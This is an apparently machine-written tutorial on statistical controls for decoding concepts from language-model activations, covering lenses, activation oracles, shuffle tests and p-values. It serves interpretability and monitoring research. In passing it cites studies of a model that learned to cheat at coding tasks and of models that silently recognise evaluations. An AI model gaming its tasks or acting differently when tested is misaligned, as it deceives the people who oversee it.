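# Choosing null hypotheses when decoding concepts from a fixed candidate list

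## How a fixed list turns an activation into a named concept

Concept decoding methods describe a language model's internal state in words. A researcher takes the numbers that the model computes partway through a text, scores them against a candidate list of named concepts, and reports the names that score best. The list might contain names of algorithms, goals that the model could be pursuing, or words related to deception. Safety researchers value these methods because a model's written answer may not mention everything that went into it. But a name can also score well for reasons unrelated to the state under study, such as being a very common word or already appearing in the text that the model is processing. Researchers test these other explanations with controls, which repeat the analysis with one ingredient changed. The right control depends on which explanation they want to test.

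### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The largest GPT-2 model first converts each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and then revises that vector 48 times, once in each of its layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an update and adds it on. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes this as

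h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn is the update from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is the update from a block that works on one token position at a time. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position.

After the last layer, the model turns a vector back into a word using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final activation by W_U gives each token a score, which is the inner product of the activation with that token's row (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The softmax function then rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. W_U fits only the last layer. The model has no equivalent dictionary for an activation from layer 20, so researchers have to supply one.

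### The logit lens and the J-lens

The simplest approach is to use W_U anyway. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and named it the logit lens, a logit being a token's score before softmax. Early layers often gave nonsense, and middle layers gave plausible predictions. After the fragment "an aut", one layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", as in autoreceptor, before later layers settled on "oregressive", as in autoregressive. When the method works, it does so because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep them all in similar coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers contribute nothing. That assumption fails for several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where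 the lens is useful, it is biased towards certain vocabulary items. Their tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what the remaining layers do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it at Anthropic. Nudge the activation at one layer and one position, and the final-layer activations at that position and at later ones will shift. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge. A matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, records how far each final number moves per unit change in each original number. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes a general tendency to produce a word with whatever the model happens to be doing there. So the researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand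 prompts that resemble training text:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

This leaves one matrix per layer. To read an activation h from that layer, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before unembedding. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula gives back the logit lens.

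The output, called a readout, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is high if the activation would, on average across contexts, push the model to produce that token now or later. In one trial, the researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" scored highest across a range of layers. The method works in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they become predictions of the next token.

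For anyone working with a list, the formula simplifies. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and norm divides all of them by the same positive number. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out, the rank of a word w therefore depends on a single inner product, d(w)·h, where d(w) is a fixed direction for that word. Now split h into the average activation at that layer, h̄, and whatever is left:

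d(w)·h = d(w)·h̄ + d(w)·(h − h̄)

Only the second term depends on the activation being decoded. The first term is the same for every text but can differ from word to word. It corresponds roughly to the word's background score, which is the score the word receives on activations unrelated to it. The J-lens formula does not remove this term.

Each of these directions belongs to a single token, which is a problem for names that span several. A high score for "black" might reflect a black hole or black coffee, an example from Gong and colleagues. The first token of an algorithm's name can be even less specific. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) lists these first tokens in order to stop models from writing the names. The list includes "Ed" for Edmonds-Karp, a method for network flow problems, and "B" for breadth-first search, so a high J-lens score for "B" is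 very weak evidence of breadth-first search.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a template lens, which gives whole words and phrases directions of their own. It starts from a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that break off just before w would naturally come, without using w anywhere. A passage for "sorting" might describe a program that puts customer records in date order, and stop at "programmers call this step". The researchers run the model on the passages for w and average the activations at the final position, which gives a vector μ_w. Then they compute

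t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation over the passages for all words, and subtracting it (centring) removes what the passages have in common. Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely activations spread in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse (whitening) shrinks the directions in which activations vary widely regardless of the word, so the template reflects differences specific to w. The small term λI keeps the inversion stable. The score of w for a new activation is the projection of that activation onto t_w.

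Stein's lemma explains why a template should resemble the J-lens. If x is a Gaussian random vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, then the average gradient of a smooth function g(x) equals Σ⁻¹ times the average of g(x)(x − μ). Let x be an activation and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The average gradient is then close to what the J-lens measures, the effect of the activation on the word. The other side of the equation is the template, up to a factor for how probable w is overall. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the match is loose, and a template is still essentially a record of which activations come before which words. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the model's answer in early layers and misses the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues also had to delete a few words that kept turning up on unrelated transcripts.

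With a template lens, the candidate list is a file. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, includes one for the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 words and phrases, and an extended version with 13,731. The entries include "ice cream" and "what this means". The lens cannot return a concept that is missing from the file, whatever the activation contains, and adding one takes a few hundred runs of the model. The J-lens needs no such list, and *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that fitting it takes only about ten prompts of 128 tokens.

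### Decoders that answer questions

A lens applies one fixed linear map. Other decoders are themselves language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The question comes with placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

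h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

From there the oracle runs as usual and writes an answer. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions in a model's system prompt, yes/no questions such as whether a review is positive, and predictions of the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. In one test, the target model plays a guessing game in which it hints at a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it, and the researchers ask the oracle for the word.

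An open-ended question has no candidate list until the researcher restricts the answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model had recognised a prompt as a test: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" In one version, a prefix forced the reply to be "evaluation" or "deployment", and the score was the difference between the two words' logits. They averaged the scores over both orders of the options because an option's position can affect the answer.

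This flexibility makes trained decoders harder to check than lenses. An oracle can rebuild the text around the activation and answer from that text, as any reader of the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Barez and colleagues describe such shortcuts as severe and prevalent in existing decoders.

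### Forced choice and open ranking

An analyst can use a candidate list in two ways with any decoder. In a forced choice, the analyst scores only the listed candidates and reports the one with the highest score. In an open ranking, the analyst ranks the whole vocabulary and counts how many listed words appear near the top. The restricted oracle question about evaluation and deployment is a forced choice. Gurnee and colleagues used an open ranking to count how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten of the J-lens readout of a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks.

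Decoding from a fixed list always selects one of the candidates, even when none fits. Suppose the list is *sorting*, *hashing* and *search*, and the activation comes from a model reading a lasagne recipe. If the logits are −11.0, −12.2 and −11.6, which would rank all three far down the vocabulary, *sorting* is still selected because its logit is the highest of the three. Applying softmax to the three candidates alone gives 54 per cent for *sorting*, 30 for *search* and 16 for *hashing*. Logits of 3.0, 1.8 and 2.4 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the percentages don't show whether any candidate fits.

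The remedy is to allow the answer "none of these", for instance by setting a threshold that the highest score must pass. Choosing a sensible threshold requires some idea of the background scores, which also affect accuracy. If *search* has a high enough background score, it may win on nearly every activation. On a test set where half the problems call for search, the decoder would then be right about half the time without distinguishing between problems, while random guessing among three names would be right only a third of the time.

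An open ranking has the advantage that it can return none of the listed words, but it can also produce hits by chance. If ranks were random, five listed words in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would place about 0.001 words in the top ten of any one readout. An analyst who scans 25 layers at 40 token positions inspects 1,000 readouts, so they should expect about one hit. Ranks are not random, and words with high background scores will appear more often than that. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the concept may be absent, or its name may be missing from the list or split into several tokens.

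Some analyses fall between an open ranking and a forced choice. Donnelly and colleagues also summed the probability that J-lens readouts gave to groups of evaluation words, deployment words and unrelated control words. The probability on each group can be close to zero, as in an open ranking. They also tried the difference between the evaluation and deployment groups as a score, which is positive or negative for almost any activation and so behaves like a forced choice. The Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues generates candidate phrases for each activation and then ranks them together with the ordinary vocabulary, so a phrase comes first only if it scores higher than every token in that vocabulary.

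### Null hypotheses and controls

Suppose *search* scores highest on the candidate list for a model solving a puzzle, and the researcher concludes that the activation represents a search algorithm. A null hypothesis is an explicit explanation of how that score could arise without the claimed concept in the activation. A control repeats the analysis under conditions where the null hypothesis still predicts a high score but the researcher's claim does not. If the score stays high, the null hypothesis remains a possible explanation. A sharp drop is evidence against that null hypothesis, though others may still explain the original score.

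The idea is older than the J-lens. Researchers have long trained probes, small classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. A probe can do well because it has enough capacity to fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers test for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. With a candidate list, the rival explanations more often concern the words themselves and the text around them.

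Word frequency is how common a word is in ordinary text. A lens scores words by how strongly an activation favours producing them, so a frequent word, which models produce often, may have an advantage on every activation. For example, "search" is much more common than "hashing", so it could get the highest score even on a puzzle that the model solves by hashing.

Concept breadth is the range of contexts and word forms that raise a candidate's score. Job hunting, missing hikers, web pages and database queries could all raise the score for *search*, and an analyst may also count "searching" and "searched" as hits. Breadth often goes with frequency, but an uncommon word can still be broad. "Hash" is fairly uncommon, yet it is used in talking about cryptography, breakfast, social media and data structures.

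Prompt leakage means that the answer, or a strong cue to it, is present in the text that the model or the decoder received. If the prompt asks for a list of names in alphabetical order, a high score for *sorting* adds little to what anyone could learn from the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues mentioned a target concept in a prompt without instructing the model to think about it, the concept reached the top of the J-lens readout on most trials in two of their three tasks. An explicit instruction to concentrate on the concept increased that rate only modestly. With a trained decoder, the answer can also leak through the question, which may name the options, or through text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the prompt's text from the activation. An answer obtained by text inversion does come from the activation and may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the model worked out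 the concept for itself, because the activation may hold only a trace of the words in the prompt.

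## What each null hypothesis says and how to test it

A researcher can randomly reassign the correct answers among the problems and score the decoder again. Every candidate keeps its background score, so if accuracy falls, word popularity alone cannot explain the original result, though prompt leakage still could. The researcher can instead replace the listed words with equally common ones. A drop in accuracy is then evidence against word frequency as the explanation, but this control doesn't test concept breadth. The last column of the table assumes that the real score clearly beat the control.

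| Control | What changes | What stays fixed | Null hypothesis | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Which answer goes with which readout | All readouts and answers, and how often each name wins | The decoder's choices are unrelated to the individual problem | Prompt leakage; inference by the decoder; concept breadth |
| Shuffled training labels | The labels on a probe's training examples | Activations, label counts, type of probe | A probe this flexible would do as well on noise | Prompt leakage; other properties that go along with the real labels |
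| Control task | Each word's label, drawn at random once and then kept | Activations, set of labels, one label per word | The probe memorises labels word by word | Prompt leakage; other properties that go along with the real labels |
| Frequency-matched words | The words on the list | Activations, layers, positions, cut-off for a hit | Any equally common words would score as well | Concept breadth; a topic that the prompt shares with the list |
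| Random directions | The direction of the concept's vector | The vector's length, the layer, the position | Any vector of that size would do the same | Other concepts that share part of the direction |
| Text-only baseline | No activations | Text, candidate list, answers | A reader of the text would do as well | Cues that the baseline missed |
| Randomised model | The trained weights | Architecture, text, decoding method | The result does not depend on anything the model learned | Anything else that the model learned |
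| Comparison model | The model, in favour of one without the property | Prompts, candidate list, decoding method | The prompts or ordinary training produce the score | Side effects of the training that created the property |

One claim may need several null hypotheses. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a token's row in the unembedding matrix whether the word belongs to a category, such as nouns for animals. The classifiers might have relied on similarities in word length or frequency, so the researchers also tried a classifier that used only such metadata. They also replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on the metadata, and they shuffled the labels among tokens with similar metadata. In the smallest Pythia model they studied, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffles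 by training step 1,000 of 143,000.

Controls with similar names can also test different things. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers found a direction that tracks whether a model judges an answer to be correct, and added it to the model's activations. With Yes and No as the options, this moved the verdict towards the positive one in all 14 combinations of model and data set. Adding random directions had essentially no effect, which is evidence against the idea that adding any vector of that size would change the verdict. But a random direction may lie in a part of the activation space that the model hardly uses, while a direction fitted to data usually does not. So the researchers also added directions fitted to shuffled labels, and these had essentially no effect either.

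Researchers can create several nulls by randomising a model to different degrees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists randomising all the weights, randomising the weights in one block, randomly rotating the activations and using partly trained checkpoints, and recommends that researchers report which they chose. A probe can do well even on a network with random weights, because the network still passes on some information about its input words.

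### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 programming problems, 60 call for sorting, 20 for hashing and 20 for search. A decoder picks one of these three names for each problem. It picks *sorting* 70 times (52 correct), *hashing* 15 times (9 correct) and *search* 15 times (9 correct), so its accuracy is 70 per cent.

Someone who guessed uniformly among three names would get 33 per cent, which makes the decoder look very good. Someone who always said *sorting* would get 60 per cent. For the shuffled control, the researcher keeps the decoder's 100 answers and the 100 correct ones but pairs them at random. Each *sorting* answer then lands on a sorting problem with probability 0.6, and each *hashing* or *search* answer lands on a problem of its own kind with probability 0.2. The expected accuracy is

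0.70 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.48

Of the 37 points by which the decoder beats uniform guessing, 15 come from giving a common answer often. The other 22 depend on which answer it gives to which problem, and they are spread unevenly across problem types. The decoder gets 52 sorting problems and 9 hashing problems right, compared with averages of 42 and 3 if its answers were shuffled.

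The 48 per cent figure is specific to this decoder, and another decoder using the same list could have a different one. A decoder that always answered *sorting* would get 60 per cent both before and after shuffling, so the gap would be zero. A decoder with the example's mix of answers but 55 per cent accuracy would beat its shuffled control, so its readouts would carry some information about the problems. However, someone who only wanted the most correct answers would do better to ignore the readouts and always answer *sorting*.

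Shuffling preserves a word's overall popularity because every *sorting* answer is still there afterwards, but it breaks the link between a leaked cue and the correct answer. Suppose that 40 of the sorting problems contain the phrase "in ascending order" and that the decoder picks up nothing else. The phrase helps before shuffling because it comes from the same problem as the correct answer. After shuffling, it matches the answer only as often as chance would predict. Accuracy falls to 48 per cent, exactly as it would if the decoder had read a choice of algorithm from the activation, so both explanations predict a large drop.

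Shuffling also fails to rule out inference by the decoder, for the same reason. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a language model acting as a judge inferred an answer from a list of tokens decoded from another model's activations. Shuffling the lists showed that the judge relied on content specific to each example, but did not show how much of the reasoning the judge did itself. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, the judge did no better than a simple rule that takes the top number. When they kept names of chemical elements and other context but removed the two numbers that the hidden sum required, accuracy dropped to 39.2 per cent on the model DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 per cent on Kimi K2. The judge needed both the numbers and the context, and used the names to work out which numbers mattered.

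### When a reader of the text does nearly as well

Now suppose a text-only baseline reads the same 100 problems, chooses from the same three names and gets 68 right. The shuffled control still shows that the decoder's answers depend on the problem. But the decoder's 70 per cent accuracy is no longer good evidence that the model chose an algorithm internally, because the baseline gets nearly the same accuracy from the wording of the problems alone.

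The difference is two problems, and comparing the two predictors problem by problem tests whether chance could explain it. Suppose both are right on 62 problems, only the decoder on 8 and only the baseline on 6. If neither were better, those 14 disagreements would behave like coin tosses, and 14 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 about 79 per cent of the time. The researcher can still claim that the activation carries information about the type of problem, but not that it carries more than the baseline got from the wording. They also can't conclude that the model did not choose an algorithm, because on these problems a model that chose one and a model that only registered the wording would mostly produce the same answers.

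Better test problems would help more than a better decoder. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that repeat the same evidence word for word and change only the question. In one example, the evidence is that treated and comparison schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports a key assumption of a study on sixth-grade mathematics, but it is the wrong evidence for a study on ninth-grade mathematics. The candidate labels were *Favors*, *Challenges*, *Unresolved* and *Wrong Target*. A pair counted only if the decoder labelled both prompts correctly, so a decoder that only reacted to favourable wording would fail. A linear readout of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations got 21 of 49 pairs right. Three text-only baselines got at most four, and the same readout got none when the researchers removed either the evidence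 or the question from the model's prompt.

That gap is much larger than two problems in 100, but its meaning depends on how well the baseline extracts information from the text. Kong and Li's baselines were two small text encoders and a method based on word and character counts, each with a linear classifier on top. Two human reviewers, who also had only the text, both chose the correct label for 94 of the 98 prompts, so the text contained the answer but the baselines could not extract it. More generally, when a label depends only on the prompt, a model's activations cannot contain more information about it than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. The activations can make that information much easier to extract, and comparing them with a text-only baseline measures how much easier, but only relative to that baseline. A stronger method may close the gap. This argument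 does not apply when the answer is a fact about the model, such as a goal it acquired in training, because the text may not contain that information at all.

### From shuffles to a p-value

A single shuffle gives one accuracy, which will rarely be exactly 48 per cent. In the example, accuracies from repeated shuffles have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so 70 per cent is nearly six standard deviations above their mean. To turn this into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, the researcher shuffles B times, counts the b shuffles that match or beat the real result, and computes

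p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

We add one to the numerator and denominator because the real pairing is itself one of the possible pairings. If the null hypothesis is true, the real pairing is no different from a shuffled one, so its result is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results. If none of 999 shuffles reaches 70 per cent, p is 1/1000, or 0.001.

Many researchers have used b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/B meets the threshold when b is 0 or 1. Those are two of 21 equally likely outcomes, so the false positive rate is 9.5 per cent instead of 5. The problem is worse with many tests. If 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 will have p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has a real effect, and no correction for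 multiple testing can raise those p-values above zero.

The number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles, p cannot go below 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the result is. He and colleagues used 20 for each word category, so a category reached p ≤ 0.05 only if its result beat all 20. More shuffles lower this limit, unless the data have too few distinct arrangements. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested whether directions that change a model's behaviour cluster apart from those that change its self-reports. There are only 21 ways to split its seven directions two against five, and p was the minimum, 1/21, for every model. A second test, with four directions split two against two, had three possible arrangements, so p could not go below 1/3. The paper treats the size and consistency of the effect as the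 result, not its significance.

A trivial effect can also have a tiny p-value. With 10,000 problems in the same proportions as the example, the standard deviation of shuffled accuracy would be about 0.4 points. The difference between 49.5 and 48 per cent accuracy would then be clearly significant but of no practical interest.

A comparison with a baseline needs more care, because the baseline is also an estimate. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had memorised a benchmark by training probes to separate suspected items from reference items, then subtracting an estimate of how much differences in surface text contributed. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun held that estimate fixed across shuffles. But the estimate depended on how the data were randomly split, and it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much across splits as the null distribution did.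 When Braun included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745. A researcher whose decoder scores 70 per cent against a baseline of 68 per cent has the same problem if the baseline would score 65 or 71 per cent after retraining.

### Exchangeability

Shuffling is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Let r_i be the readout for problem i and y_i its correct answer. If the readouts are unrelated to the answers, the shuffled pairs (r_1, y_π(1)), …, (r_n, y_π(n)) must be jointly as probable as the original pairs for every rearrangement π that the researcher might use.

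Prompts from a template break this condition. Suppose the 100 problems come from 20 templates, with five versions of each that differ only in names and numbers. The five versions share a correct answer, and their readouts will be similar because their wording is nearly identical. If the decoder happens to match the correct answer on one version, it will probably match it on all five. Shuffling problems individually can assign *sorting* to one version and *hashing* to its near-copies, which could never happen in the real data. A lucky match counts five times in the real data and once in the shuffles, so the shuffled accuracies vary too little.

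Shuffling each template's answers as a block fixes this. Suppose the decoder always gives the same answer to all five versions of a template, is right on 14 of the 20 templates, and uses the three names in the same proportions as before. Accuracy is still 70 per cent, and shuffles still average 48. If the researcher shuffles individual problems, the standard deviation is 3.8 points and the result looks overwhelming. It rises to 8.7 points with whole templates, because the effective sample is 20 rather than 100, and 70 per cent is then only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With five templates, three for sorting and one each for hashing and search, there would be only 20 ways to assign the answers, so p could not go below 0.05.

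Statisticians who analyse brain scans have worked out in detail how to shuffle observations that depend on one another. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes whole-block exchangeability, where blocks swap positions but keep their internal order, from within-block exchangeability, where observations swap positions only inside their own block. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks keeps the false positive rate under control even when the dependence is strong. Block shuffling does lose some power, because fewer rearrangements are available.

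Kong and Li faced a harder version of the template problem, because their 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios and prompts from the same scenario could have different labels. For each shuffle, they drew one relabelling per scenario, such as turning every *Favors* into *Challenges*, and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. They then retrained the readout and tested it on the 49 pairs, which they left intact.

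The blocks may consist of words instead of prompts. He et al. at first split tokens at random between training and test sets, so "dog" could be in one and "Dog" in the other. When they kept all variants of a word together, median accuracy at the end of training fell only from 0.874 to 0.841. But for one category, nouns for relations, accuracy fell to 0.500, which is chance. Its 24 tokens came from 14 words, and the classifier had succeeded only by recognising variants of words it had already seen.

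*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares a model's outputs on an original and an altered prompt by computing similarities between pairs of outputs. Similarities that share an output are correlated, so the method shuffles the outputs and recomputes the similarities. By the same reasoning, 5,000 readouts from one prompt are not 5,000 independent observations, so a test should shuffle prompts rather than individual readouts.

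Some data sets are not exchangeable no matter how the researcher arranges the blocks. Braun's method requires that someone who saw only the text of an item could not tell which set it came from better than chance. Many earlier tests of memorisation fail this requirement because their two sets come from different dates and so differ in topic and style. A test that shuffles the labels would then reject the null hypothesis even for a model that had memorised nothing. A study of deception that compared honest customer-service chats with deceptive poker games would have the same problem.

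### Searching many layers, positions and words

The first calculation of chance hits, with five words and 1,000 readouts, gave about one. Larger searches are common. Take a list of 28 words, the length of one that researchers have published for detecting evaluation awareness, and count a hit whenever a listed word reaches the top ten of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An analyst who scans 25 layers at 200 positions inspects 5,000 readouts. If ranks were random, the expected number of hits would be

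28 × (10 / 100,000) × 25 × 200 = 14

This average is correct even if the readouts are correlated, but correlation makes the hits cluster. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so a word that reaches the top ten at layer 14 will often reach it at layers 13 and 15 too. A chance match can then look like a sustained signal, and some transcripts will have many more than 14 hits while others have none.

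The remedy is to repeat the whole search inside each shuffle. Suppose an analyst has 50 prompts that are tests and 50 that are ordinary requests, and looks for the combination of word and layer where hits differ most between the two groups. In each shuffle, the analyst reassigns the group labels, searches all the combinations again and records the largest difference. The p-value compares the largest real difference with these largest shuffled differences. Shuffling the labels only for the combination that won the original search would be wrong, because the real difference would have been picked as the largest of many and the shuffled differences would not. With a fixed lens, the full procedure takes little compute, since the readouts stay the same and only the counting changes.

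*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows roughly how much searching over layers can raise a score by itself. Its probes predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. They are scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged between 0.539 and 0.578 for the four writing styles in the study and reached 0.622 in the most extreme case. Real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, so the finding holds up. But shuffled labels can produce a best-layer score of 0.60, which would look like modest success if compared with 0.5.

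Any other choice that depends on the labels also has to be made again for each shuffle. In one of their tests, Kong and Li did this for the strength of regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a probe fits its training data. In Braun's simulations without any real effect, resampling the items without retraining the probe gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time, in conditions where shuffling the labels and retraining the probe gave 2 per cent.

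### Any signal, or more than comparable lists

Shuffling prompts and replacing words can give opposite results on the same data. Geneticists faced this problem two decades ago, when they began to test whether a set of related genes was more active in, say, patients than in healthy people. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguished two null hypotheses that researchers had been confusing. The self-contained null is that no gene in the set differs between the groups. The competitive null is that genes in the set differ no more often than genes outside it. If we replace the gene set with a candidate list and people with prompts, the self-contained null becomes that no listed word responds to the condition, and the competitive null becomes that the listed words respond no more than other words do.

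The self-contained null is usually much easier to reject than the competitive null. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* found that two self-contained methods frequently reported every gene set as significant, while several competitive methods frequently reported none. The same problem could arise with word lists. Deceptive and honest transcripts differ in topic, tone and length, so even the scores of cookery words might differ between them. Shuffling the transcript labels would then give a small p-value for both the cookery list and the deception list. The researcher needs comparison lists to show that the scores of deception words differ more than those of other words.

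Tests that use a comparison list can give too many false alarms when the items in a set are correlated, as Goeman and Bühlmann showed in a simulation. They generated 10,000 genes for 20 subjects, in sets of 100, with no real differences between the two groups of subjects. A standard competitive test, which treats genes as independent draws, worked well when the genes were uncorrelated. When genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.5, the test gave a false alarm 49 times in 1,000 instead of the intended once. Correlated genes tend to rise and fall together, so a whole set can rank highly by chance.

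If related words for deception, such as "fake", "trick" and "lie", have similar directions in a lens, their scores will rise together on some transcripts and fall together on others. Suppose we compare the deception list with a hundred lists of equally common but unrelated words. The totals for those lists will vary less, because changes in their words' scores partly cancel out. The deception list could then score higher than nearly all of them on one transcript, even if its average across transcripts is no higher than theirs. Comparison lists with themes of their own, such as weather or furniture, are fairer because their words' scores also rise and fall together.

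Goeman and Bühlmann also pointed out that the two ways of sampling support predictions about different things. A p-value from resampling genes concerns what would happen with new genes and the same people. They criticised an earlier claim that such a method could give meaningful statistics from a single pair of subjects, without replicating the experiment. The equivalent for a language model is one transcript and 1,000 replacement lists. A tiny p-value from that analysis would mean that the listed words rank unusually high on this transcript, but not that they would on another, however many lists the researcher drew.

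Goeman and Bühlmann advised testing the self-contained null by shuffling subjects, which gives valid p-values without assuming that genes are independent. They accepted that the result can be uninteresting when nearly everything differs, as between cancerous and normal tissue. Nearly everything often differs between transcripts too, so a monitoring study has reason to test the competitive null instead, but with transcripts as the sampling unit. It can subtract the average score of the matched lists from the score of the real list within each transcript, then shuffle the transcript labels. Goeman and Bühlmann warned that in hybrids of this type, the shuffles guarantee the false positive rate only under the stronger null that nothing differs between the groups, inside or outside the set. The size of the difference between the real list and the matched lists is therefore at least as informative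 as the p-value.

### Control tasks for trained decoders

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used an early form of the random-label test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, drawn in proportion to the real frequencies, and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb throughout. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

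A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. Hewitt and Liang called the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3 per cent, but 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shuffling the label of every occurrence separately would not have revealed this difference in selectivity, because the probes would have had no consistent rule to memorise. Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

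*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The task allows each word only one label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy, whereas in real sentences a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. One probe it tested scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Yet other evidence in the paper suggested that this probe was the most selective of those tested. An activation that makes word identity easy to read helps any probe memorise the labels, so a high control score partly reflects the activation.

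The same idea applies to shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers took activations from along a model's written reasoning, inserted them into another run, and trained probes to predict which insertions would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and differences among those activations. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for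 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot account for their scores.

How much of this applies to a candidate list depends on the decoder. The J-lens has no labels to memorise, but template lenses and activation oracles learn from examples. An oracle could learn that the answer to questions about programming prompts is usually *sorting*, and give that answer whenever an activation suggests code. It would then easily beat a shuffled control on a test set that mixes programming problems with other material. Shuffling answers only among the programming problems would remove this advantage.

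## Measurements of the candidate words: frequency, breadth and labels

Shuffling the answers keeps every candidate's background score fixed, but it doesn't show how large that score is or what causes it. Several studies have measured the causes directly, often while looking for something else. They found that a word's frequency, the words related to it and the analyst's choice of name can change which candidate scores highest.

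### Word frequency

Belrose and colleagues put a number on the logit lens's bias when they introduced the tuned lens. For each token v, they averaged two probabilities over a large body of text: p(v) from the model's final output, and q_ℓ(v) from the lens at layer ℓ. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average as the model does. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

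D(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

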